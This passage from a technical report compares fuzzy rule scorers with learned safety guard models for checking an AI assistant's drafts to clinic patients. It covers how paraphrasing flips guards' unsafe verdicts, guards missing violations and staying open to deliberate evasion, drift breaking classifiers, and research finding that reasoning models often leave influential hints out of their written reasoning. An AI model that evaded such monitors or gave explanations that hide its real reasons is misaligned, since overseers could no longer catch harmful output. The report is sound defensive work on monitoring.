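Readability also involved a tradeoff here, since the main result came from fitted probes, which cut successful attacks on a standard benchmark from 39.4% to 3.3%. The probes' logs contain a category and a score, but no concept behind the score that a person could examine. Either approach would help the clinic only if its language model has an internal signal for something like "tells a patient to delay urgent care", which would need to be tested.

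### Whether a guard's explanation is its reason

Some guard models write an explanation with their verdict, but this does not necessarily remove the need for readable rules. An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the verdict. An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful, and training often does little to make it faithful. FlexGuard, for example, was rewarded in training for its categories and scores, and it could earn those rewards with a rationale that played no part in its decision.

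In the rule-deletion test, DynaGuard-8B usually kept its "unsafe" verdict after the rule that the text broke was deleted. This is a reason to doubt the model's explanations, because for those texts, any explanation that cited the rule would have been wrong about the cause of the verdict.

General reasoning models also often leave out of their written reasoning something that influenced their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Those models are now old and were not guards, so the percentages may not hold for current guard models.

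A clinic can test an explanation itself by deleting the passage it cites and scoring the draft again. If the score hardly changes, the explanation probably didn't give the real reason for the score. It may still be useful, because a note such as "the reply advises waiting two days despite raised carbon dioxide" shows the clinician where to look, and the clinician can judge the point on its merits.

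### What the law and the standards ask

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), in force since 1 August 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment. The clinic's assistant would probably be a device under the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) because it advises individual patients about medicines. That regulation has applied since 26 May 2021 and requires outside assessment for most software of this kind.

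The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. The people who oversee them must be able to disregard an output or stop the system. The Act does not require a readable model, so a guard without one could comply if it had good logs, documentation and human oversight. The 2024 text applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a clinic should confirm the date in the current consolidated text.

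It is debatable whether hand-written fuzzy rules count as AI under the Act. Its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules that people define, but include systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. The question hardly matters for the clinic, because its pipeline also contains a language model.

The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In a February 2025 ruling on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy this right. If the right covered a decision of the clinic's pipeline, the clinic would have to explain in plain terms how it had used the patient's data, and publishing the membership functions would not be enough.

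In June 2024 the American, Canadian and British regulators published joint, non-binding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, along with the basis for its outputs where that is available. Since December 2016, American law has also exempted some decision-support software from device regulation if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that writes to patients.

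The main general standard for functional safety in industry is IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010. It calls for developers to trace each safety requirement through to a test and to analyse the impact of every change, which corresponds closely to the abilities to check and change a scorer. It recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at all but the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, discusses how to use AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. Four fixed rules are much easier to document under IEC 61508 than a guard model. However, if a language model checks the claims for *u*, the developers have to make a safety case for that model too.

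## How each scorer fails when inputs or conditions change

A clinic tests and approves a scorer under the conditions at the time, but the language model, the checking program and the patients can all change afterwards. A scorer is brittle if a small change in its inputs or conditions causes a large rise in wrong routes, including both misses and false alarms. Here, a change is small if the correct route stays the same, as when someone rewords a sentence without altering its meaning.

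### Small changes in a signal

Suppose the clinic kept the doctors' four conclusions but replaced its fuzzy terms with crisp ones, so that *h* is high at 4 or above and *u* is high at 0.3 or above. The table compares two nearly identical drafts under both versions, with "and" calculated as a product in the fuzzy one.

| Draft | Crisp rules | Fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 3.9, two of ten claims unsupported | 0.10, release | 0.38, second check |
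| *h* = 4.0, three of ten claims unsupported | 0.90, clinician | 0.48, second check |

Under the crisp rules, a tiny change can move a draft straight from release to a clinician. The fuzzy rules prevent this because the band for the second check, which lies between those two outcomes, is 0.3 wide. One more unsupported claim in ten raises the fuzzy score by at most 0.1, and one more point of *h* raises it by at most 0.125.

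But fuzzy sets do not reduce the number of drafts that move to a neighbouring route. When three of a draft's ten claims are unsupported, the crisp scorer has one cut-off for *h*, at 4, and the fuzzy scorer has two, at 2.89 and 5.56. If the values of *h* were spread evenly and the doctors' table were wrong by 0.1, the fuzzy scorer would misroute twice as many of these drafts as the crisp scorer.

Learned classifiers can also be smooth. The logistic regression σ(0.5*h* + 4*u* − 5) happens to have the same largest possible score changes as the fuzzy rules, 0.1 for one claim and 0.125 for one point of *h*.

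Even a fuzzy system can have sudden jumps in its output. *Fuzzy Inference Engine Specification for PID Auto-Tuning Control* (Kanagawa, 2026) describes a 1987 program that adjusts an industrial controller. The program sorts each measurement into a range before looking up its degree of membership, and its first stage ignores degrees below 0.8. When one measurement rises from 0.99 to 1.00, its degree of membership in "big" rises from 0.2 to 0.9. If the other measurement is between 1,000 and 5,000, the first stage's correction then jumps from 0 to 37. An engineer who wants smooth behaviour from a fuzzy system has to check for it.

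### Changes in the settings

Designers choose membership curves and operators partly by habit, so it matters how much the results depend on them. In *Sensitivity analysis of a fuzzy expert system for modelling dependencies*, Zio, Baraldi and colleagues (2007) studied a system that rates how strongly a failure in one emergency task at a nuclear power plant affects the next. The system uses factors such as the time between the tasks and whether the same people perform both. When they replaced triangular curves with trapezoids on the same base, "low" remained the best-supported level of dependence in their case study.

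The degrees behind that answer did change. When one input rose from 0.09 to 0.10, the degree of "zero dependence" fell from 0.54 to 0.49 with triangles and stayed at 0.87 with trapezoids. Elsewhere the degrees changed more sharply with trapezoids, because their sides are steeper. After rescaling the degrees to add up to 1, Zio and colleagues found little difference between the shapes. They present these results, which come from a single scenario, as preliminary.

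*A fuzzy data-driven reliability analysis for risk assessment and decision making* reports a similar result for a fuel distribution system. Triangular and trapezoidal membership functions with the same end points gave the same overall reliability, but the choice of shape changed the importance ranking of a couple of failure events. That choice might therefore change what an engineer using the ranking inspects first.

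Both studies kept the end points fixed, but for the clinic these matter more than the curve's shape. Drafts with three of ten claims unsupported go to a clinician when *h* is at least 5.56. If the doctors replaced the straight line for "high consequence" with an S-shaped curve between the same end points, 3*t*² − 2*t*³ with *t* = (*h* − 2)/4, this cut-off would fall to 5.17. Keeping the straight line but moving its upper end from 6 to 7 would raise the cut-off to 6.44, a shift more than twice as large.

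Engineers have also varied operators and defuzzification methods together with the curves. They ran 99 pairs of inputs through a fuzzy module that scores risks to building costs, using 32 combinations of settings. For an unlikely event with a minor effect, the scores spanned at least 0.17 to 0.29, with a standard deviation of 17.5% of the mean. For an equally unlikely event with a medium effect, the standard deviation was only 0.15% of the mean. A team that tests its settings on a few typical cases could easily miss the inputs for which the settings change the score substantially.

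The shape of the curves also matters when an algorithm fits them to data. In *Decision Support Systems Using Intelligent Paradigms*, a neuro-fuzzy system with 81 rules had about half as much training error with Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves as with trapezoidal ones. Training can compensate for some poor choices of settings, but rules set by hand don't get this correction. Without training, Allo-Self-RAG lost five points on TriviaQA.

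### Drift in a signal

Suppose a draft has *h* = 6 and ten claims, three of them unsupported. "High consequence" holds fully, and "high unsupported share" holds to degree 0.5. Using the product for "and" gives a score of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.70, and the draft goes to a clinician.

The clinic then updates the model inside its checking program, and the new version splits text into smaller claims. It finds 15 claims in the same draft, and the same three are unsupported. Now *u* is 0.2, its degree of "high" is 0.25, and the score is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.60. The rules haven't changed and the draft is as dangerous as before, but it now gets only a second check, and no program raised an error.

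Crisp rules fail in the same way. The draft's crisp score falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which also means a second check. The regression's score falls from 0.31 to 0.23, below the clinician threshold of 0.26 considered earlier. Any scorer that uses *u* depends on what the checking program counts as a claim.

A classifier that uses the draft's embedding does not use *u*, but it depends on the model that computes the embedding. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained logistic regressions to recognise toxic comments, then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate a model update. ROC-AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

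The paper's formula implies that the noise turns each embedding by about 31 degrees, although the paper calls the noise tiny and puts the turn at about one degree. The formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, which produces a noise vector of length 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, compared with an embedding length of 1. The appendix also warns that real updates may cause a different kind of drift. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that classifiers collapse after small updates to the embedding model, but a clinic should still retrain or retest its classifier whenever that model changes.

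Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 while the classifier became useless, and 72% of its errors came with confidence above 0.8. This can happen because the formula bases confidence on how far the weighted sum is from zero. If a harmful draft has a weighted sum of 2, the classifier calls it harmful with 88% confidence. If drift subtracts 4, the sum is −2, and the classifier calls the draft harmless with the same confidence.

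### New kinds of case

Suppose the clinic extends its assistant to teenage patients, and a draft tells a parent about their child's confidential appointment. The record supports every claim, so *u* is 0, and appointment messages have *h* = 3. The fuzzy score is 0.2, so the pipeline releases the draft. The rule for low consequence and low unsupported share fires at a strength of 0.75, so a safeguard that looks for weakly firing rules would not stop the draft either.

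Crisp rules would release the draft too, because neither signal measures a breach of confidentiality. The doctors can add a signal or a veto, but only after someone has thought of the problem. A classifier that reads the text might recognise the disclosure from similar training examples, or it might give the draft a low risk score with high confidence.

Researchers have measured failures under changed inputs or conditions far more for learned guards than for fuzzy scorers. None of the five research questions in Dowlatshahi and Beiranvand's review concerns drift or changed inputs, and the review lists the lack of standard fuzzy benchmarks as a gap. The lack of reported collapses among fuzzy scorers is therefore not evidence that they are robust.

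One competition entry allows a comparison between learned classifiers and crisp rules. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a task of classifying traces, which are records of a language model's work on a request, as safe or unsafe. A fine-tuned text model, XLM-RoBERTa, had an F1 of 0.834 on validation data that resembled its training data, but only 0.448 on the competition's test.

The team then wrote a simple rule that labels a trace safe if the request was harmless or the model refused it, and unsafe otherwise. This rule scored 0.640 on the test. Its advantage may come largely from its inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model than XLM-RoBERTa, classified each request as harmful or harmless, and more than 100 text patterns in 22 languages detected refusals. The result supports splitting a hard judgement into questions whose answers change less between datasets, but it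 doesn't show that rules beat a classifier given the same two inputs.

*UniGuard* does not claim that its guard is robust to entirely new safety domains or policies, although the guard performed well on some policies it was not trained on.

In the domain tests by Kang and colleagues, WildGuard caught 88% of violations in online communities but 64% in law and 50% in computer code. The guards also tended to miss violations rather than raise false alarms, which is the more dangerous error for the clinic. All 19 guards remained vulnerable to deliberate evasion.

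### A change of language

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in ten African languages. The researchers started from questions by 155 experts, including health workers. For each question, they used language models to write a policy and two conversations, one that follows the policy and one that breaks it. The table gives F1 scores for some of the guards and for DeepSeek-3.1, a general model.

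| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

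The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model lost 43 points, more than twice as many as the smaller one, so a clinic cannot assume that a bigger guard will lose fewer points. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard unrelated to the POLY-GUARD benchmark, improved slightly, but in every language setting its F1 stayed below 67, the score from flagging everything on a balanced test.

Some of the losses may come from the translations. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and discarded translations that scored poorly on an automatic check, but native speakers checked samples in only four languages. Error rates also varied widely between languages. When everything was in the African language, the models misclassified 24% of conversations in Swahili and 44% in Nyanja.

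The doctors' rules contain no English text to translate, but the checking program may fail. If it cannot match a Swahili claim to an English record, *u* rises and the clinician gets more false alarms. If it fails to recognise a claim, it leaves the claim out of the count, and *u* can fall. If it finds no claims, *u* is zero divided by zero, and software that replaces this with 0 will make the draft look fully supported.

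Embedding-based classifiers have a similar dependence. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built filters to keep a Japanese chatbot on the topic of export controls. One filter averaged the embeddings of 86 relevant questions and refused any question too far from that average. The choice of embedding model strongly affected whether the Japanese filters still worked on English questions, so a clinic would have to test the model and language it planned to use together.

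### A change of wording

Crisp keyword rules are especially sensitive to wording. Rzepka and colleagues describe them as fast and transparent, but easily defeated by synonyms, spelling variants and paraphrases. A veto that searches for "stop taking" would miss "skip your tablets until Friday".

Learned guards can recognise many paraphrases, but a change in wording can still change their verdicts. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), one guard rated the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 98% safe but rated another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", 41% safe, so the second counted as unsafe.

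The researchers had a language model paraphrase responses and measured how often at least one paraphrase changed the guard's verdict. A response counted as confidently unsafe if its original safety score was 0.25 or lower, and confidently safe if it was 0.75 or higher.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
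| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Paraphrasing a response hardly ever changed a "safe" verdict, but it changed many confident "unsafe" ones. In a clinic, a dangerous draft could therefore get through because of its phrasing. The figures for unsafe responses are rough, since values such as exactly 75% and 60% suggest that there were few of them. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, because the same small language model wrote them and judged whether they were equivalent.

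Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. The average rate of changed verdicts fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian. Accuracy on a separate test rose by about two points for both.

The training had mixed results on styles it did not include, such as legal language and pirate talk, although the paper reports that the gains carry over to them. It made unsafe verdicts more stable, but among confidently safe responses, the rate of changed verdicts in these styles rose from 6% to 10% for Llama Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian. A clinic that adopted the training might therefore see more false alarms when patients or doctors write in an unusual style.

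The checking program processes the wording of a draft, though the clinic's fuzzy rules never do. If that program is a language model, rewording a claim can change *u*.

### When a language model runs the rules

A developer could paste the fuzzy rules into a prompt and ask a language model for the score. In *Deterministic Compliance Failures in Large Language Models*, Kanagawa (2026) tested this with the 1987 controller program, in the six-model trial mentioned earlier. Each model received the full specification and had to work through four cases without writing code, showing each step. A run passed only if the model took the correct route through the rules and got every number right.

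Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all four cases. Gemini Think, Copilot Think Deeper and the free version of ChatGPT passed three each, Copilot Smart passed two and Gemini Flash passed none. Nine of the 24 runs failed, and the failures fell into seven patterns.

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread a table | 3 | Gemini Think used row 22 instead of 21 and answered 25 instead of 20 |
| Misapplied a threshold | 1 | Gemini Flash averaged two labels when only one applied |
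| Missed a second label | 1 | Gemini Flash used one label when two applied equally |
| Overrode a stated degree | 1 | ChatGPT chose a label with degree 0 over two with degree 0.9 |
| Skipped the averaging | 1 | Copilot Think Deeper found both labels, used one and answered 18 instead of 15 |
| Invented a table row | 1 | Gemini Flash used a row 19 that did not exist |
| Failed to stop | 1 | Copilot Smart reached a valid result and then ran another stage |

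In a second trial, Gemini Flash again failed every case. ChatGPT repeated its error, this time giving the degree as 1.0 shortly after correctly reading it as 0.

The evidence is too thin to support Kanagawa's conclusions that the failures come from the way language models generate text and that more tests would not change the verdict. One of the six models made no errors, but its success is also uncertain, since a model that handled only 47% of such cases correctly would still have a 5% chance of passing all four. The specification also contains a mistake that may have confused some models in the case that required averaging. Its worked example of the averaging step gives row 18 the value 15, while the table gives 12 for row 18 and 15 for row 19.

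Even without these doubts, there would be a case for running the arithmetic in ordinary code. A language model that scored 99% of drafts correctly would still get 1,000 out of 100,000 wrong, with no advantage over code. A language model can help write the code, but someone has to test it against scores worked out by hand. Kanagawa tried to rebuild the controller program mainly with Gemini Flash, found that it kept altering the logic, and finished the work alone.

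### What monitoring can detect

Different failures need different checks, and most of the checks require no new labels.

| Failure | Check | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in a signal after an update | Rescore a fixed set of drafts and compare signals and routes | No |
| Classifier broken by a new embedding model | Rescore a fixed set that doctors have already labelled | No |
| Sensitivity to wording | Score several paraphrases of the same draft | No |
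| Many drafts near a threshold | Count the scores within 0.05 of it | No |
| Error in the arithmetic | Compare the code with scores worked out by hand | No |
| New kind of harm | Have doctors read a sample of released drafts | Yes |

Rescoring a fixed set of drafts would have caught the clinic's drift on the day of the update. The score for the draft with *h* = 6 would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.60, and an engineer could have traced the change to *u* and then to the number of claims. The clinic would have to store the full drafts and the matching records, because rescoring from saved values of *u* would miss the change in how the checker computes it.

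Counting how many drafts take each route takes less work, but the result is harder to interpret. If the clinic writes 10,000 drafts a week and normally sends 2% to a clinician, it should expect to send about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. A week with only 150 would clearly signal that something has changed. The language model may have improved, or the checker may have started to miss unsupported claims. The fixed set helps to separate these explanations, because the old drafts in it stay the same when the language model improves.

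A learned classifier's average confidence gives poor warning of failure. In the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, it fell from 0.85 to 0.73, so a monitor that only checked whether it was above 0.7 would have raised no alarm. A monitor that compared it with the previous week's value would probably have detected the fall, but could not have identified which verdicts were wrong. Sahoo and colleagues recommend testing the classifier on labelled examples at every model update.

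A second model can help find a guard's errors. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained or prompted models to predict whether a guard's verdict was correct, then tested them on datasets not used in the training or prompts. The baseline, always trusting the guard, is as accurate as the guard itself. Models that learned from examples in their prompt beat this baseline by 10 to 26 percentage points. Embedding-based models, which need less compute, beat it by 1 to 14 points. The gains generally shrank as the guards became more accurate.

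The clinic could use such a model to choose which released drafts its doctors read, but some drafts should be chosen at random, because the second model may miss the same new harm. If one released draft in 1,000 contained a new kind of harm, the doctors would need to read about 3,000 random drafts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which would take 150 hours at three minutes each. Patient complaints and staff reports may reveal the problem sooner, so the clinic should link each one to the stored draft, its signals and the version of every program that scored it.

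## Hand-set rules and fitted models compared on the same signals

Fuzzy scorers and learned classifiers differ in their inputs and in how their parameters are set, and most comparisons vary both at once.

| Input | Numbers set by hand | Numbers fitted to examples |
|---|---|---|
| A few signals | The clinic's fuzzy rules, the Caprini score | Logistic regression, ANFIS |
| The text | Keyword rules | Guard models, embedding classifiers |

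A guard may beat the fuzzy rules simply because the text contains information that *h* and *u* lack. A fair test of fuzzy logic compares scorers within the top row and gives both the same signals. Allo-Self-RAG's gains don't come from such a test, because its rules used an external signal that the weighted sum did not have.

### The four rules as a regression

When "and" is computed as a product, the clinic's four rules reduce to the formula given earlier, 0.1 + 0.4*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.1*ab*, where *a* is the degree of "high consequence" and *b* is the degree of "high unsupported share". This formula has the form of a linear regression with an interaction term, which multiplies two inputs.

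The translation also works in reverse. Any regression *c*₀ + *c*₁*a* + *c*₂*b* + *c*₃*ab* is the same function as four fuzzy rules with these conclusions:

| Consequence | Unsupported share | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | *c*₀ |
| Low | High | *c*₀ + *c*₂ |
| High | Low | *c*₀ + *c*₁ |
| High | High | *c*₀ + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ |

A team could fit the regression to labelled drafts, write it out as four rules, and give those to the doctors. Once the curves are fixed, the two scorers differ only in where their four numbers come from.

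Fitting could produce numbers very different from those the doctors chose. Suppose 1,000 of the labelled drafts were fully high on both signals, 6 of those were harmful, and every other draft was also fully high or fully low on each signal. Fitting would set the high-high conclusion to 0.006, the observed frequency of harm, compared with the doctors' 0.9. The clinic could compare the fitted score directly with a threshold derived from costs, such as 0.002. But the label "harmful" applies equally to two days of soreness and a serious clot, so the fitted score would no longer reflect severity. To keep severity in the score, the team would have to fit the rules to the amount of harm instead.

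Using the minimum for "and" makes the formula messier, but the score is still a weighted sum of the four conclusions, so the same fitting method works. A complete rule base for four signals with two terms each has 16 rules and corresponds to a regression with 16 coefficients, including one for the interaction of all four signals. The rule base includes that interaction automatically, although few statisticians would add it to a regression without a strong reason.

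### How ANFIS fits the curves too

Roger Jang introduced ANFIS in 1993 to fit the membership functions as well as the rules' conclusions. *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control* (Jang and Sun, 1995) describes it as a five-layer network that carries out the ordinary Takagi-Sugeno calculation one step at a time. Training changes only the membership functions and the conclusions, and each round has two passes. The forward pass holds the membership functions fixed and finds the conclusions by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between scores and labels. This takes a single calculation because the score is linear in the conclusions. The backward pass holds the conclusions fixed and adjusts the membership functions slightly to reduce the error. In one of their tests, Jang and Sun found that training without least squares would take ten times as long.

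For the clinic, ANFIS would fit eight numbers: the four rule conclusions and the two end points of each "high" curve. If each rule concluded with a linear formula instead of a constant, ANFIS would fit 16.

In their main demonstration, Jang and Sun predicted a chaotic time series generated from an equation. They fitted 104 parameters in 16 rules to 500 examples, then predicted the next 500 values. The typical error was 0.7% of the series' standard deviation, compared with 2% for a neural network and 4% for a polynomial, both taken from an earlier study. The series had no random noise, which makes it possible to fit so many parameters to so few examples. Harm labels, by contrast, are noisy, and nearly all of them would be "harmless".

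### Fitted fuzzy systems against other fitted models

*Gradient-Optimized Fuzzy Classifier* (Sieverding, Steffen and Cohen, 2025) compared a fully fitted fuzzy system with five standard models on five public datasets. Two of the standard models combine many decision trees. A random forest averages trees grown on random parts of the data, and XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

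| Model | German credit | Breast cancer | Car evaluation | Heart disease | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy system | 80.6 | 98.9 | 95.3 | 87.6 | 100 |
| Random forest | 78.0 | 97.9 | 92.8 | 80.3 | 100 |
| XGBoost | 74.8 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 81.6 | 97.8 |
| Logistic regression | 75.6 | 95.8 | 90.3 | 81.6 | 93.3 |
| Support vector machine | 70.4 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 80.0 |
| Neural network | 64.4 | 92.3 | 98.4 | 78.9 | 97.8 |

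The fuzzy system came first or tied for first on four of the five datasets, but Sieverding and colleagues ran only that system themselves and copied the other figures from charts in the repository that hosts the data. On heart disease, every copied figure is a multiple of 1/76, which suggests a single test group of 76 patients. The fuzzy system's figure is an average over five groups, apparently of 48 or 49 patients each. The researchers also removed two signals from the heart data, though the other models may have used them, and rescaled all signals to run from 0 to 1. Support vector machines are sensitive to scale, so their low score of 80% on the wine data may mean that nobody rescaled the signals for the copied results.

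The fuzzy system for heart disease had 300 rules for a dataset of 303 patients. Even if its lead is real, it isn't evidence that a rule base small enough to read would do as well.

Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) provide a better comparison in *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent*, where they tested all the models themselves, using 40 datasets. They set the curves for "low", "medium" and "high" with a fixed formula based on the distribution of each signal's values, then fitted the rules.

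| Model | Accuracy | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules found by genetic search | 70.5% | 7 | 2.2 |
| Fuzzy rules, strongest rule decides | 76.9% | 14 | 1.9 |
| Fuzzy rules, contributions added | 78.0% | 32 | 1.3 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 80.7% | 40 | 5.8 |
| Linear model | 82.2% | – | – |
| Neural network | 82.8% | – | – |
| Random forest | 85.9% | – | – |

The linear model beat the best fuzzy rules by four points, probably because the fuzzy model was restricted to a few short rules or because those rules were difficult to train. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues suspect instead that converting the signals into fuzzy terms limited the rules' accuracy. But when they gave a neural network the degrees of membership instead of the original values, its score rose slightly to 83.3%, so the three terms kept nearly all the useful information.

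*A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems* (2025) also compares models on identical splits of the data. Random forest and XGBoost, both with default settings, ranked first and second on average, ahead of a classifier that learned fuzzy rules. The two tree-based models did best on the test data even though they classified the training data perfectly on many datasets, which can be a sign of memorising.

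All the fuzzy systems in these comparisons had rules fitted to data, whereas the clinic's doctors chose the numbers themselves. The results are therefore evidence of how well fuzzy systems perform after training, but they don't test numbers chosen by experts.

### Equal weights

The best evidence on hand-set numbers comes from older work that does not involve fuzzy logic. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to best predict the outcome, as in a regression. An improper model gets its weights some other way, such as by weighting every signal equally. Dawes presents evidence that even improper models predict numerical outcomes better than experts' intuition.

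One of Dawes's examples subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. Harford (2026) reports in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that the result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples. In an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reviewed cases in which even random weights beat human judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. The signals had to be coded so that each rose or fell steadily with the outcome. Both *h* and *u* should meet that condition, because doctors know which direction is dangerous even when they can't say how much the risk changes.

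The exact weights matter little. Suppose two uncorrelated signals have the same spread and the best weights are 2 and 1. Scores computed with equal weights then have a correlation of 3/√10, or about 0.95, with the best possible scores. If the signals have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the correlation between the two sets of scores rises to 0.98. If the signals are uncorrelated but the second is given the wrong sign, it falls to 0.32.

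Equal weights also have no estimation error, whereas a regression fitted to a small sample partly fits chance patterns in that sample. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman's conclusion that equal weights are likely to predict new cases as accurately as the regression that was best in the original sample. A 2004 study by Jason Dana and Dawes found that simple weights often beat regression even with 100 observations per signal, when the outcome was hard to predict and every signal was related to it. Regression does better when there is enough data and the outcome is predictable.

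The clinic's rules are close to the equal-weight model 0.1 + 0.4*a* + 0.4*b*. The two give the same scores for low-low, high-low and high-high drafts, and they never differ by more than 0.1. The draft with *h* = 5 and three of ten claims unsupported scores 0.60 with equal weights and 0.5875 with the rules. Dawes's findings therefore give equal reason to trust the doctors' rules and a plain sum to rank drafts sensibly, but they don't help the clinic place its thresholds.

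### Points in whole numbers

Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed a method for fitting point scores that are as simple as hand-written ones. Teams often build a point score by fitting a regression and rounding its weights, which can discard useful signals. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.1 round to 0, 0, 0 and 1, although the first three signals together matter more than the fourth. Ustun and Rudin instead search directly for the whole-number weights that minimise the training loss plus a fixed penalty for each signal used, which keeps the score short.

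In 2017, neurologists published a seizure-risk score built this way for hospital patients whose brain activity was being monitored. It has six yes-or-no items, one worth two points and the others worth one each. A total of 0 means a risk below 5%, and a total of 5 means a risk of 88%. Each total therefore corresponds to a specific level of risk, unlike the clinic's 0.65. The original search for such scores could be slow, but in 2022 Rudin's group published a faster algorithm that also returns many scores of nearly equal accuracy, so doctors can choose one that makes medical sense.

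Multiplying the clinic's formula by ten gives 1 + 4*a* + 3*b* + *ab*, which already has whole-number weights. A team could keep the doctors' curves and use Ustun and Rudin's method to fit those weights.

### Checklists that count faults

Equal weights work poorly when one signal matters far more than the rest. *RubRIX* (Goel, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scores language models' replies to people who care for relatives, many of whom have dementia. A second language model answers 29 yes-or-no questions about each reply, covering faults such as stigma, false information and ignored distress. The risk score is the share of questions it flags, so each question has equal weight.

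Each fault adds 1/29 (0.034) to the score, however serious it is. In one example, a carer reported that their father had said he wanted to kill himself, and GPT-4o-mini's reply discussed pain medication and catheters without addressing the threat. If the evaluator flagged only that omission, the reply would score 0.034, which is better than GPT-4o-mini's average of 0.043 on the dementia questions. A reply with three trivial faults would score 0.10.

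An equal-weight score can track harm poorly here, as measured by the correlation used for two signals. If 29 unrelated faults were equally common and one did 100 times as much harm as each of the others, the score's correlation with harm would be only 0.24. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no flags may obscure differences in severity.

The flags also guided rewrites. After one rewrite, the average score fell by 97% for GPT-4o-mini on the dementia questions, and by between 25% and 98% across the six models on questions about other kinds of care. The same evaluator wrote the advice for the rewrite and then scored the result, so part of the drop may only reflect the models following its advice. Clinicians who compared 50 pairs of replies found consistent but modest improvements in tone and acknowledging distress, but also some new errors, including a reference to a "sunshine list"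 that may not exist.

*Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) is another checklist that limits how far good ratings can offset a bad one. It rates financial documents from 0 to 5 on seven qualities, such as accuracy and traceable evidence, and takes a weighted average. A document with six ratings of 5 and one of 0 would average 4.3, above the recommended minimum of 4. The standard therefore also requires at least 3 on every quality, which works like a veto rule because other ratings can't make up for a failure.

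Ahuja describes the default weights as "not empirically derived" and uses equal weights for the main results. The suggested improvement is to record which documents reviewers accept and fit the weights to those decisions. But the ratings may be a bigger problem than the weights. Four language models rated the same documents, and the rankings of 20 model-task combinations based on GPT-5.5's ratings and on Gemini 2.5 Pro's had a correlation of 0.03. Changing the weights can't make a score reliable if its signals depend that much on which model rates the documents.

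### How many harmful drafts fitting needs

The number of harmful examples usually limits a fitted scorer more than the total number of examples does. By an old rule of thumb in medical statistics, a model needs at least ten cases with the outcome for each fitted weight. The clinic's regression has three weights besides the constant, so it would need at least 30 harmful drafts. If one draft in a thousand is harmful, doctors would have to label about 30,000 random drafts, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each.

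Later simulations showed that no single ratio suits every problem. Richard Riley and his colleagues instead calculate the sample size from several criteria, one of which limits overfitting:

*n* = *p* / ((*S* − 1) ln(1 − *R*²/*S*)).

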